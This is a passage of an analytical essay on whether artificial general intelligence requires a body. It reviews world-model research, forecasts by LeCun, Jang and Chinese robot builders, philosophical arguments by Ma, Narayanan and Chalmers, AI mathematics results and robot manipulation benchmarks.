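This is good evidence that video can replace much of the robot data for simple skills, but the test was small. The robot also picked up and placed a box more often than it managed just to grasp one, which looks odd, so differences between tasks may reflect their set-up as much as their difficulty.

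The team also compared V-JEPA 2 with Cosmos, a video generator from Nvidia, in one of the laboratories. Cosmos took four minutes to plan each movement and never successfully picked up and placed an object. V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds, tried ten times as many candidate movements at each stage of the search, and succeeded with the cup in 80% of trials and the box in 50%. But at 16 seconds for each of 18 movements, planning alone takes almost five minutes per object, longer than a ten-year-old would need to clear the table.

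V-JEPA 2 also depended on people for some of the planning. For each pick-and-place task, they supplied three photographs, showing the gripper holding the object, the object near its destination and the finished job. Small prediction errors add up over long plans, and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. The team also had to try several camera positions before finding one that worked.

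### What has happened since

AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 but has published little about its progress. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), which summarizes a TechCrunch article from September, cites the company as a leading example of the field's secrecy. Most of the public evidence about JEPAs since V-JEPA 2 therefore comes from other groups.

Fu, Siebert and colleagues (2026), in *LeWAM*, addressed the slow search. Their small model learns to propose sensible actions while learning to predict their effects, so the planner doesn't start from random guesses. Across ten simulated tasks, it reached the goal 93.5% of the time, compared with 50.9% for LeWorldModel, an earlier JEPA that LeCun presents in his slides, and it planned about 32 times faster. On four tasks with more distant goals, it succeeded 46.2% of the time, compared with 10.9%,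 a large improvement that still left more failures than successes. On physical robots, the model was only competitive with established methods.

Touch also seems to matter, as Brooks would expect. In *Touch-JEPA* (2026), a planner based on an updated V-JEPA succeeded in 27 of 50 scenes on one task and 23 of 50 on another. A planner whose encodings also carried information about touch succeeded in 43 and 42. But its developers needed only limited touch data and got much of the remaining information from video of hands and objects, so the result is stronger evidence against using ordinary video encodings alone than against LeCun's general approach.

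### LeCun's dates for human-level AI

LeCun prefers the term "human-level AI" to "AGI". In his 2026 slides, he calls the phrase "artificial general intelligence" senseless because human intelligence is highly specialized. In a July 2026 reply to Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine learning researcher at New York University, he said that the "G in AGI is nonsense". This objection to the word is not a reason to expect AGI any later. Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, for example, requires only that an AI match a well-educated adult, whose intelligence may be as specialized as LeCun says.

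His estimates have varied:

- **June 2022:** The position paper described the design but gave no date for human-level AI.
- **March 2024:** On Lex Fridman's podcast he expected it to take at least a decade and probably much longer, which means 2034 or later. He said that systems would first have to learn how the world works from video, remember, reason and plan at several levels, and that all of this would then have to work together.
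- **Late 2024:** On social media he wrote that it would take several years, if not a decade. He saw no disagreement with OpenAI's Sam Altman, who had written of a few thousand days, and took this to mean about six to nine years, or 2030 to 2033. He added that it could take much longer.
- **January 2025:** At Davos he predicted that a new paradigm would displace today's language models within three to five years, or by about 2028 to 2030. This is a date for the architecture, not for human-level AI.
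- **April 2026:** His slides say there is "no question that machines will eventually surpass humans", without a date.

Nearly all of the wait in his 2024 estimates is for model design. In March he listed capabilities that he thinks current architectures can't provide, plus the work of combining them and scaling them up. None of his estimates depends on how many robots companies build. His T_body is the year a model can learn enough from video and a little robot data, which could come before good household robots do. If current architectures are enough, most of his reason for the wait disappears.

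LeCun's estimates are also rough. Between March and late 2024, the lower end fell from ten years to several, although no new architecture had appeared. He knows the technical obstacles well, but he hasn't published a calculation of how long they will take to overcome.

### Do robots need the new design?

The main reply is that existing kinds of model already control robots. A vision-language-action model is a language model that can process images and has been trained further on demonstrations to produce robot movements. World-action models predict both the robot's actions and what will happen next, and many start from video generators. One example is Praxis-1, from the video company Runway. According to Le Fil Robotique's *Runway présente Praxis-1, un modèle du monde et d'action pour la robotique* (2026), it learned mostly from third-person video rather than from teleoperation. LeCun, by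 contrast, says in his slides that world models should not be video generators. If Praxis-1 and its successors keep improving, a developer could accept the weak thesis and still not need a JEPA.

Direct comparisons favor JEPAs, but not by a consistent margin. *JEPA-ICL* (2026) trained a JEPA-based robot model on 15 tasks, then gave it ten demonstrations of each new task. It succeeded on the new tasks 79% of the time, compared with 77% for a world-action model called Zero-WAM and 57.5% for GR00T N1.6, Nvidia's vision-language-action model. On tasks it had already seen, the JEPA model led Zero-WAM by 12 percentage points. GR00T may have done worse partly because it had only a written description of the task, while the other two also had a video of a person doing it.

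Researchers can also combine the designs. *JEPA-WAM* (2026) describes a model that predicts in V-JEPA's encodings and scored 79.2% on LIBERO-Plus, a test of how well robots perform tasks when the scene changes. When its developers built the same method into π0.5, an existing vision-language-action model, the score rose to 86.3%. This suggests that researchers may not need to abandon their existing models, as LeCun says they do, even if he may be right about what models should predict.

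Nobody has yet tested the existing designs at full scale either. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, found in data through 2025 that the largest models for robot manipulation typically train with about 1% as much computing power as frontier AI models in other fields. Poor results at that scale don't show that the architecture is at fault. But more computing power doesn't guarantee better results. By Epoch's estimates, the version of Cosmos that lost to V-JEPA 2 had used about 60 times as much computing power.

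To find out whether a new kind of model is needed, researchers would have to train both kinds at several sizes, using the same video and robot data and the same computing power. They should test the models on long tasks in unfamiliar homes, without supplying photographs of the intermediate steps. LeCun's case would be much stronger if the existing designs stopped improving while JEPAs kept getting better. If both kept improving at similar rates, a new architecture might make learning more efficient without being necessary.

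Even a clear win for JEPAs wouldn't necessarily mean that AGI would arrive late. LeCun's premise could be true and still imply almost no delay if developers can add the winning method to existing models in a few months, as the π0.5 experiment suggests for one robot skill test. The delay would be long only if an important part of the design, such as planning at several levels, is still missing and will take years to invent.

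## The view that a body is needed and could arrive soon

AGI could need a body and still arrive early, if good enough robots arrive soon and learn quickly. Few people have publicly argued for this whole position, though. The Chinese scientists who say that AGI needs embodiment generally don't say when AGI will arrive, and the robot builders who give early dates are usually predicting useful robots, not AGI.

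### What Chinese scientists and officials say

Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *China’s Embodied AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), collected statements by prominent Chinese scientists along with government plans. They conclude that many of China's top AI scientists consider embodiment in the physical world the best way to AGI and "perhaps" the only one. The statements themselves vary more than this suggests:

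- Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, said in 2023 that future AGI "needs to have embodied entities that interact with the real physical world".
- Lu Cewu of Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Wang He of Peking University call large models' lack of physical interaction a bottleneck on the path to AGI.
- Wang Yequan of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Sun Aixin of NTU Singapore say that embodied AI is either an essential pathway to AGI or part of its definition.
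- Huang Tiejun, who founded the Beijing academy, names three paths to AGI: large models trained on big data, embodied models, and emulation of the brain.

Yao comes closest to the strong thesis. Huang lists embodiment as only one of three options, although he also expects AGI to come from connecting large models to the physical world. Wang Yequan and Sun don't say whether AGI needs a body to learn or only by definition, and the two readings can give different dates for its arrival.

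Many of these researchers also apply the term "embodiment" to AI in virtual worlds. A survey by Liu Yang and colleagues, which Hannas and colleagues cite, includes simulators. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence has an experimental AI "child", Tong Tong, that develops by interacting with its surroundings. If embodiment is defined this broadly, much of the Chinese case supports only the weak thesis, as the Western academic papers do.

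The government plans do contain dates, but for industry:

- **By 2027:** Beijing's city government wants more than 100 key technologies, about 10,000 embodied robots in use, and an industry worth 100 billion yuan ($13.8 billion).
- **By 2028:** Shanghai wants breakthroughs in embodied models and internationally leading products.
- **By 2030:** A development zone in Beijing wants a complete local supply chain for embodied robots.

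China's premier included embodied intelligence in the annual work report for the first time in March 2025, and in October the Communist Party's Central Committee chose it for accelerated development. Beijing and Shanghai have had innovation centers for humanoid robots since 2023, and other cities have followed, some with centers for collecting robot data. Eight leading universities plan to offer a degree in embodied intelligence.

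Hannas and colleagues report no date for AGI from any of these plans or scientists. A Chinese grading standard from October 2024 makes AGI the fifth and last stage of embodied intelligence but gives no timetable. The neuroscientist Pu Muming mentions "5 to 10 years", but only as the period in which he expects humanoid robots with advanced AI to be the most active field.

The spending is also weak evidence that Chinese officials think AGI needs a body. China has so many factories that it has good reason to want robots anyway. One Shanghai AI center also hosted about 255 companies working on large language models in April 2025. Hannas and colleagues warn that the work may produce more capable robots without bringing AGI any closer.

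### Jang's argument that both kinds of AGI arrive together

Eric Jang, who then led AI at the humanoid robot company 1X, argued in a March 2024 blog post that AGI would arrive soon, though he didn't claim that thinking requires a body. He argued that "disembodied AGI and robotic AGI happen at roughly the same time" because chatbot and robot developers face the same engineering problems.

Jang listed four problems that both groups share: storing and searching huge amounts of data, finding out whether a model can handle the situation it is in, predicting the consequences of an action before taking it, and getting models to improve from experience. A robot can't be sure that the light came on after it pressed the switch, or even that it pressed the switch. Jang expected software agents to face the same kind of uncertainty once they dealt with customers or ordered taxis. He added that the hardware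 was ready and that papers from the previous ten years already contained all the necessary pieces.

If Jang is right, AGI would arrive at about the same time whether or not it needs a body. But two fields can share a problem and solve it years apart. One reason, from Jang's own comparison, is that robot developers had more video than they could process, while language model developers were running out of text. A program can also attempt a coding problem thousands of times in an hour and check each answer automatically, which a robot washing dishes can't do. And Jang acknowledged that most AI companies never have to deal with motors, electromagnetic interference or fast-moving limbs.

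Since then, AI without a body has moved ahead. In a February post on automated research, Jang (2026) wrote that general-purpose thinking machines could now tackle almost any short digital problem, but he described nothing comparable for robots. In *Smooth Exponentials for Robotics* (2026), published that September, he wrote that robotics was in the early days of its own exponential growth and expected a rise like that of language models, perhaps compressed into 12 to 24 months. He also repeated his prediction from an April talk that the first two or three general-purpose home robots would go on sale in October 2027. They would do simple fetching and tidying or fold laundry. He expected them to interest a few thousand enthusiasts but not to replace a person.

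So the two have not advanced together, although Jang's dates put them a few years apart rather than decades. The mechanism he proposed has held up better than the timing. He reports that general models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now do some robot tasks competently without robot-specific training. He also no longer believes that home robots will need millions of hours of teleoperation in customers' homes, because models can learn most of what they need from other data.

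Jang left 1X in January 2026. In *Leaving 1X* (2026), he still expected house robots to be as common as air conditioners "soon". He no longer speaks for a robot company, but he isn't a disinterested observer, because he spent almost four years at one and has invested in startups.

### Forecasts from robot builders

Chinese robot executives have given more precise dates for what they call the "ChatGPT moment" of embodied AI. The best known is Wang Xingxing, the founder of Unitree, whose humanoid robots dance and do backflips on Chinese television. Another is Wang Xiaogang, the chairman of ACE Robotics, a startup that develops AI models for other companies' robots.

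| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang Xingxing | August 2025 | Breakthrough for robots | By 2030 |
| Wang Xingxing | November 2025 | "ChatGPT moment" | 2026 or 2027 |
| Wang Xingxing | August 2026 | "ChatGPT moment" | 2028 or 2029 at the fastest; 2031 or even 2036 at the slowest |
| Wang Xingxing | October 2026 | "ChatGPT moment" | Possibly 2027 or 2028 |
| Wang Xiaogang | August 2026 | "ChatGPT moment" | End of 2027, with broad commercial use in 2031 or 2032 |
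| Jang | April 2026 | First general-purpose home robots on sale | October 2027 |

Wang Xingxing's forecasts have moved back and forth by years within 14 months, so his latest one deserves little weight by itself. He attributed the October change to progress in general AI models. According to China Daily's *Unitree chief says humanoid AI's 'ChatGPT moment' arriving in 1-2 yrs* (2026), he said his biggest mistake of the past decade was "not believing in AI enough", and that GPT-7, which he expects in 2027, might completely solve the field's current bottlenecks.

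Wang Xiaogang's forecast depends on how much data ACE Robotics can gather. In an interview published in the Gulf Times article *ACE Robotics chairman says robot brains will have 'ChatGPT moment'* (2026), he said that the whole industry had gathered only about 100,000 hours of data, which was far too little, and that ACE expected to have tens of millions of hours within two years. If ACE misses that target, his predicted date should move later too.

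Both men have a lot of money at stake. ACE raised more than $100 million in the first half of 2026 and wants to list on the stock market as soon as it can. Chinese rules usually require three fiscal years of operation first, and ACE began in July 2025, so a breakthrough at the end of 2027 would be well timed for a listing. Unitree's founder hasn't always talked up his company's shares, though. He gave his cautious August forecast the day after they rose 460% on their first day of trading (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *CEO of viral backflipping robot company says robots may be years from*).

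Not all robot builders give early dates. In ZURB's *Robots got a base model and a ticker symbol*, Peggy Johnson, who runs Agility Robotics, says a robot in your home is more than ten years away. Agility's robots work in warehouses, so predicting a late date for home robots does little harm to its business.

### What a "ChatGPT moment" would consist of

Wang Xingxing defines it as the point when robots can complete about 80% of tasks in 80% of unfamiliar settings, following spoken or written instructions. A robot that did this but failed at everything in the remaining settings would complete 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of tasks overall. The definition doesn't specify the tasks, or how quickly or safely the robot must do them. Wang Xiaogang's forecast includes no threshold.

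Figure ran the closest published test in September 2026. TMTPost's *具身智能，卡在哪*, a Chinese commentary on what is holding embodied AI back, reports that Figure's robots succeeded in 56% of 420 attempts at chores in 30 homes they had never been in. They made beds 67% of the time, folded towels 62% of the time and tidied living rooms 40% of the time. Figure chose these three chores from the hundreds in a household, so the result is less close to 64% than it looks. The result also makes one of the boldest forecasts for 2026 look badly wrong. In *The One Nine Thesis*, Rintamaki thought that by the end of the year robots could handle objects at human speed, with 90% reliability across general tasks.

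Even a robot that met Wang Xingxing's threshold would be far from AGI. ChatGPT itself was a product that made an existing technology widely useful, and GPT-4, released a few months later, scored only 27% on Hendrycks and colleagues' test. A household robot could pass the 80% threshold without being able to do original research or keep new long-term memories. If AGI is defined by physical work, the robot would still fall short of a plumber or a surgeon, and it might not be able to assemble the Metaculus model car. TMTPost's commentary cites tests in which GPT-6 Astra succeeded at simple grasps up to 95% of the time but at inserting parts with millimeter accuracy only 10% of the time.

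The commentary uses this gap to argue against the hope that GPT-7 will solve robotics. A better general model can interpret an instruction and plan the steps, but it doesn't give a robot better hands or the experience to know how tightly to turn a particular screw. Wang Xingxing partly agrees, and said in August that his robots' movements can go wrong in "the last few centimeters or millimeters".

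If he is right about GPT-7, the strong necessity thesis would be harder to defend, because a model that had learned mostly without a body would have supplied the understanding that robots lacked, and the body would have come afterwards. Such fast progress would mean AGI arrives sooner if it is defined as including physical work, but it would also make it less likely that thinking requires a body.

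### Where this view parts from Brooks

The table compares the two positions on the five premises of the argument that AGI will arrive late because it needs a body. The right-hand column combines the views of the Chinese scientists, Jang and the builders, who don't agree on everything.

| Premise | Brooks | Those who expect bodies soon |
|---|---|---|
| 1. General intelligence requires a body or experience of a world | Argued for it in 1991 and now mostly assumes it | Many Chinese scientists accept it; the builders' forecasts don't depend on it |
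| 2. Present systems lack it | Agrees, and counts most of today's robots as lacking it too | Agree about chatbots |
| 3. Supplying it will take at least D years | Decades, for hands like a person's | About one to three years, for a generally useful robot |
| 4. Nothing can substitute for it | Rejects ordinary video as a substitute for touch | Many accept virtual worlds or recordings of people |
| 5. The work can't run in parallel, or it will finish last | His dates imply that other work will finish last | Jang expects both to finish at about the same time |

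They disagree mainly about premise 3. Some of that disagreement is about what counts as a good enough body. Brooks predicts that robot hands will still be "pathetic" in 2036 by the standard of human dexterity, but a robot with such hands could tidy most living rooms, so both forecasts could come true.

The rest concerns how much research remains. Jang says the pieces already exist, whereas Brooks allows 10 to 20 years for a new idea to become a solid laboratory demonstration. Jang traces many of the standard ingredients of today's robot models to a project he worked on from 2018 to 2021. If Brooks's period starts in 2018, it ends between 2028 and 2038, and the early end is only months after Jang's date for the first home robots. Brooks would probably count from a later year, because he thinks companies are collecting the wrong data.

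Resolving premise 3 wouldn't settle the date of AGI. Brooks forecasts 2300 mostly because he thinks human-level AI still needs an invention, so he could accept every date in the builders' table and hardly change his forecast. On the strong thesis, AGI arrives early only if L, the time a machine takes to learn through its body, is also short. If capable robots arrive in 2028 and learn for two years, AGI arrives in 2030, provided everything else is ready. If they learn for 15 years, it arrives in 2043, a year later than if robots arrived in 2040 and learned for two years.

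There are some reasons to expect L to be short. Hannas and colleagues point out that networked robots could each gather different experience and share what they learn. They also quote a 2023 paper by LeCun and others that argues that most of the work towards general AI lies in matching animals' perception and movement, and that the step from there to human-level intelligence would be "considerably smaller". But Unitree's robots still need retraining for every new task, and according to TMTPost's commentary, today's robots that fall in one home don't use that experience in the next. The builders' forecasts are about when robots will be useful, so they barely constrain L.

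## The view that general intelligence needs no body

If thinking doesn't require a body, the dispute about how soon good robots will arrive matters only for physical work. Ma and Narayanan, two researchers at the University of Southern California, argued in January 2026 that a program can get all the grounding it needs from a digital environment, without even a simulated body. The philosopher David Chalmers goes further, arguing that some thinking is possible without any senses.

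### Four properties of intelligence

Ma and Narayanan collected five established definitions of intelligence, the oldest from the psychologist David Wechsler in 1958. They concluded that an agent would satisfy all five if it had motivation, could predict what comes next, understood causes and learned from experience. They left out emotion, consciousness and the ability to invent new goals, which they consider specific to human intelligence. They then argued that an agent without a body can have each of the four properties.

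Motivation requires preferring some states of the world to others. A program that knows only which symbols tend to follow others has no basis for such a preference, so its values must come from outside the symbols. Some theorists, such as the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, trace motivation to a living body's need to keep its internal conditions stable. Ma and Narayanan reply that survival is a long and difficult goal in a changing environment, and that a program could have an equally difficult goal in a digital environment.

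They think prediction is the only property that needs no grounding. Language models can pass the Turing test after learning the statistical patterns in a huge amount of text.

To understand causes, an agent has to act and see what changes. Its environment therefore needs consistent rules, but Ma and Narayanan see no reason the rules have to be those of physics. They point out that language models perform better when they can use software tools and see the results.

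Learning from experience requires a way to tell good outcomes from bad ones and a method for reaching the good ones. People's ratings of chatbot answers can show which outcomes are good. Reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards, provides the method and has produced programs that play chess and Go better than any human. Ma and Narayanan also allow an agent to store what it learns outside itself, for example in files, so a model could qualify even if its neural network never changed after training.

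These examples come from different systems. A Go program, for example, can't hold a conversation. The examples are good evidence that none of the four properties requires a body, but they don't show how hard it would be to build one system that has all four at a human level.

### An agent on the internet

Ma and Narayanan imagine such a combined system, in which a language model runs on a server, keeps files as its memory, writes its own tools and uses the internet. A cooperative person sets its goals and carries out its requests, such as getting past a website's check for bots, but contributes no ideas.

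In their example, the agent has to earn a set amount of money by a deadline. It could fix code, process data or sell small programs, then compare the returns and put more effort into whatever pays best. They argue that an optimal version could complete arbitrarily complex tasks as well as the person helping it.

That conclusion is partly circular, since nobody knows how to build the optimal version. It also rests on the assumption that computing power and energy cost almost nothing. The human helper is a smaller problem, because the agent needs one to deal with banks and websites that are set up for people, not to make up for a limit in its thinking. But if the task were to repair a sink, the helper would be doing the essential part.

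### Objections and a concession

One objection is that computers are physical objects, so they already have bodies. Ma and Narayanan answer that a computation gives the same result on any suitable hardware, so the hardware isn't a body in the relevant sense.

Another objection is that digital environments contain too little information, and that some know-how never gets into words. They reply that digital samples can reproduce a continuous signal exactly if they are frequent enough, that human senses have limited resolution, and that text combined with images and sound conveys more than text alone. They call the shortage of information a practical limit, not a theoretical one.

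But they concede that AI will probably reach intelligence first through embodiment, because a consistent simulated environment is so complex to build. For forecasting, this may be the most important sentence in the paper. If a digital route and an embodied route can both lead to AGI, the faster one decides the date:

AGI arrives at min(T_digital, T_embodied)

Suppose, hypothetically, that the digital route would produce AGI in 2045 and the embodied route in 2038. AGI would then arrive in 2038, and that date would depend on robots even though AGI doesn't need a body. But the concession is hard to reconcile with their own thought experiment, because the internet already exists and nobody has to simulate it.

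The claim that AGI needs a body makes more sense for physical intuition, such as a feel for how objects fall. Ma and Narayanan cite AI systems that learned about gravity from visual data alone, but they admit that learning through a body is far more efficient and may be the only practical way. Their main answer is that intelligence doesn't require physical intuition.

### Does the definition assume the conclusion?

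In an appendix, Ma and Narayanan describe intelligence as "mastery over one's environment". If an agent's environment can be entirely digital, this definition makes physical skill irrelevant to intelligence, and a Go program could count as intelligent within its tiny world.

The four properties come from other people's definitions, none of which mentions a body, so they weren't chosen to exclude bodies. But one of those definitions, by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, requires an agent to achieve goals "in a wide range of environments", and the four properties leave out that breadth. An agent that can cope only with software may not meet that definition. The paper is therefore more convincing that intelligence needs no body than that general intelligence needs none.

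Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI falls in between, because it requires knowledge of the physical world but not manual skill. A machine without a body would have to get that knowledge from text, images or video, so under this definition Ma and Narayanan couldn't simply dismiss physical intuition.

### Chalmers's pure thinkers

Ma and Narayanan's agent still senses and acts on an environment. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) argues against the thesis that nothing can think unless it can sense, or once could. His counterexample is a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never sensed anything and has no mental images.

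The idea goes back at least to the eleventh century, when the philosopher Avicenna imagined a man created in midair, fully formed, with his eyes covered and his limbs apart so that he couldn't feel them. Avicenna held that this man would still know that he existed. More recently, Chalmers imagines an AI system that thinks only about arithmetic. It judges that one plus one is two, then proves that there are infinitely many primes.

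He argues in three steps:

1. We can conceive of such a system.
2. Whatever we can conceive of is possible, unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise.
3. None of the reasons that philosophers and psychologists have offered is good enough.

The argument depends mostly on step 3. Various theories hold that all thought consists partly of sensory experience, or of connections to the thinker's surroundings, tools, body or movements. Chalmers accepts that this is true of some thought. The concept of red, for instance, seems to depend on having seen red. He finds much less evidence that it is true of all thought, and arithmetic is the obvious exception. Scientists might still discover that real thinking has a hidden ingredient that requires senses. A machine without that ingredient would be doing something else, which Chalmers calls "schminking" and considers just about as good. Schminking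 would be enough for AGI under any definition based on performance.

A pure thinker couldn't fully understand redness or walking, or know how to ride a bicycle, but it could think about numbers, logic, causes and itself. If it could also read and write, it could think about Barack Obama, because the name would have reached it through a chain of speakers that leads back to him.

Chalmers says his arguments are far from conclusive, and he doesn't claim that language models think. Even if his conclusion is right, the strong necessity thesis could still be true, because it is about how intelligence can develop, and Avicenna's man comes into existence fully formed. A finished thinker might need no senses even if learning through a body were the only way to produce one. Chalmers thinks a human born without any working senses would very likely never learn to think. A better test of the strong thesis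 is what machines have learned to do without robot bodies.

### What AI has done without a robot body

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. He wrote it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. At 17 million lines, it is probably longer than all the Lean code that people have ever written, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof the next day, after confirming with two separate tools that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis and running it through several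 independent proof checkers.

The proof shows that an AI system can contribute to very long, original abstract reasoning, but not that the system could have produced the proof alone. Alpöge guided the search for months, starting from a simpler mathematical setting, and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument (MoveTheNeedle.news, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026). Other results needed less human help. OpenAI released 377 results in October, most of them from a single prompt (Torres, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, 2026).

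Three other mathematical results from 2026 show somewhat different abilities:

- In September, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which AI agents had written. Andrew Wiles had already proved the theorem in the 1990s, so this shows sustained, exact work more than discovery.
- Also in September, an OpenAI model solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for moving fluids, as Scientific American reported in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. A system can therefore do original work on the mathematics of fluids without ever having handled water.
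- Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), published in August, describes an earlier attempt on the Riemann hypothesis by an unreleased version of Claude. The attempt failed. But the hypothesis makes a claim about every point in a certain infinite set, and Claude unexpectedly improved a longstanding lower bound on the share of those points that satisfy it. An AI system can therefore make progress on a problem other than the one people set it.

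OpenAI's figures for its own research are closer to Ma and Narayanan's internet agent. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the company's estimates of how often its agents finished research tasks without human intervention:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

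This work requires planning over several hours and using tools. It also requires finding out why something failed by changing it and running it again, which is close to what Ma and Narayanan mean by understanding causes. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Both tasks are entirely digital, so the lack of a body probably doesn't explain the difference.

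The figures don't show that the agents can decide what is worth researching. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described the company's system as a research intern that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. People still set priorities and decided which ideas and results to pursue.

### Do these successes depend on checkable answers?

People who think intelligence needs a body can reply that all this work is formal or digital, and that a computer can often check the answer. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes the point about checking, though he doesn't tie it to bodies. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) says the proof relied heavily on Lean and its library of more than two million lines of mathematics, which people had spent years building. He argues that formal checking is straightforward in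 mathematics but difficult in fields such as biology, business or robotics. He compares the proof to the chess computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, which didn't lead to much outside chess.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky goes further. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a comment in which he says the same methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. He and Marcus both think testing is what matters, but they disagree about how much of the world can be tested this way.

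Whether an answer is easy to check has little to do with whether the task needs a body. A contract can be negotiated entirely by email, but it is hard to check whether someone negotiated the best possible one, while it is easy to check whether a robot put a peg in a hole. If AI is weaker outside mathematics because it gets less reliable feedback there, it needs better feedback, and a body is only one way to get it.

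An advocate of embodiment could answer that the physical world gives more feedback than any other source, and that nobody has to write it down first. When a cup slips, for example, a robot can learn at once that its grip was wrong. This is a good reason to expect bodies to be useful, but it doesn't show that every general intelligence must have a body of its own, because customers, laboratory instruments and simulators also give feedback.

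### Borrowed embodiment

The other reply is that these models are less disembodied than they look, because they learned from text by people with bodies. People who wrote about heavy boxes, for example, had lifted some. On this view, a language model gets its embodiment secondhand, from the people who wrote its training text and, in the case of chatbots, from the people whose ratings teach it which answers are better.

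Chalmers largely agrees. He says that a model trained on plenty of text about the senses has indirect sensory grounding. He cites experiments by Ellie Pavlick and others, which found that models trained on text about colors or directions represent them in nearly the same way as models also trained on images. He also notes that the text-only version of GPT-4 did about as well on standardized tests as the version that could process images. That comparison is old and fairly weak, since a law exam barely tests vision, but the color experiments show directly that text contains some of what people learn by seeing.

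The reply is probably right about where much of the models' knowledge came from, but it supports the weak necessity thesis much more than the strong one. If a model can get what it needs from text, then, as with Tan and Jaiswal's ripe banana, somebody had to have a body but the learner didn't, which only the weak thesis allows.

To rescue the strong thesis, its defenders would have to argue that borrowing stops short of general intelligence, and they could point to know-how that nobody has written down. But AI systems don't only borrow. Nobody had written a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for Claude to copy, and AlphaGo Zero became superhuman at Go, an extremely narrow domain, by playing against itself without studying any human games.

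A stronger defense would name a mental ability that AI still lacks and show that only a body can supply it. Choosing worthwhile research problems is one candidate, but it has no obvious connection to having a body. The 2026 results don't refute the strong thesis, because none of them shows every ability that AGI requires. They do leave fewer abilities for its defenders to cite, but how much they should change anyone's confidence in the thesis depends on what it had predicted.

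### The implied delay

If general intelligence needs no body, then the lack of one doesn't delay AGI under a cognitive definition. But someone who accepts everything in Ma and Narayanan's paper could expect AGI as late as 2060, because they think memory, judgment or reliable feedback will be hard to achieve.

The weak thesis might not add any delay either, if computer networks and proof checkers count as worlds that respond.

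Defining AGI to include physical work can delay its arrival by years, whether or not thinking needs a body. Suppose everything else AGI needs is ready in 2030. If AGI must also assemble the Metaculus model car, and robots can first do that in 2031, the delay is one year. If it must also do a plumber's job more cheaply than a plumber, and robots can't do that until 2040, the delay is ten years, unless AI without a body speeds up robotics in the meantime. An AI that talked a person through the plumbing wouldn't meet this definition, even if it did all the thinking.

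## How far robots are from general manual skill

An estimate of T_body, the year when good enough bodies exist, has to start from what robots can do today. Videos are a poor guide, because a company can show a robot's one good attempt and leave out the failures. Rivière and Denain (2026) looked for firmer evidence on 14 tasks in *Where Autonomy Works*, their February assessment for the research group Epoch AI.

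They considered only robots that work without a person in control and without a fixed script, which rules out most robots in today's factories. For each task they gathered what they could find on reliability, speed, cost and transfer, meaning the ability to cope with unfamiliar objects and places. They then graded whichever robot did best, whatever its shape. The scale has five grades:

- **Early research stage:** robots have shown only fragments of the task.
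- **Significant limits in lab:** robots have shown individual skills, but under severe constraints.
- **Validated in lab:** robots have shown most of the necessary abilities in controlled settings, with reasonable reliability.
- **Pilot deployment:** robots do the task in the real world, but in a limited area or role.
- **Production deployment:** robots do the task commercially, safely and well enough to be worth the money.

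| Task | Grade, February 2026 | Success rate | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assemble IKEA furniture | Early research stage | No full attempt | No figure |
| Cook simple meals | Early research stage | Unclear; individual skills only | 2.5 times slower than a person for a sandwich |
| Connect cables inside a PC | Significant limits in lab | No full attempt; 100% for four types of rigid connector | 27 seconds per connector |
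| Insert keys and other small objects | Significant limits in lab | About 52% across a set of tasks that included keys | About 5 times slower with a key |
| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | No robot does the whole job | About 40% slower at the dishwasher |
| Sort packages on a conveyor | Validated in lab | About 95% over one hour | About 4 times slower |
| Fold basic laundry | Validated in lab | 95% for T-shirts and shorts, 75% for harder items such as jeans | About 5 times slower for towels, at least 10 for jeans |
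| Pick varied items in a warehouse | Production deployment | Over 99% | Close to human |

Some of the percentages look better than the grades because they describe an easier version of the task. The 100% for cables comes from a test with stiff plugs and sockets within easy reach, whereas the graded task is inside a cramped computer case. Many of the figures come from the companies that built the robots.

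The robots in the table are specialists, and none can do everything listed. Vulcan, the Amazon arm that picks warehouse items, can handle both books and bags of sweets, but it hardly moves from its spot, works in an area closed to people and signals for help when it gets stuck. Furniture assembly is the task most like building the Metaculus model car. The most advanced furniture-assembly robot, at Berkeley, held one type of plank in place while a person drove all the screws.

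Robots do much better when they only have to travel than when they have to handle objects. They already deliver food in several cities and inspect the seabed. A robot can cross a room 10 centimeters off course without harm, but the same error would make it miss or knock over a glass it was reaching for.

### Why transfer matters more than a demonstration

Physical Intelligence, the company behind the robot model π0.5, has shown a robot unlocking a door with a key. Rivière and Denain noticed that the robot turned the key to the correct angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had practiced on that lock. If so, it would need more practice to unlock another door, and a simple machine built for one lock would do the job better.

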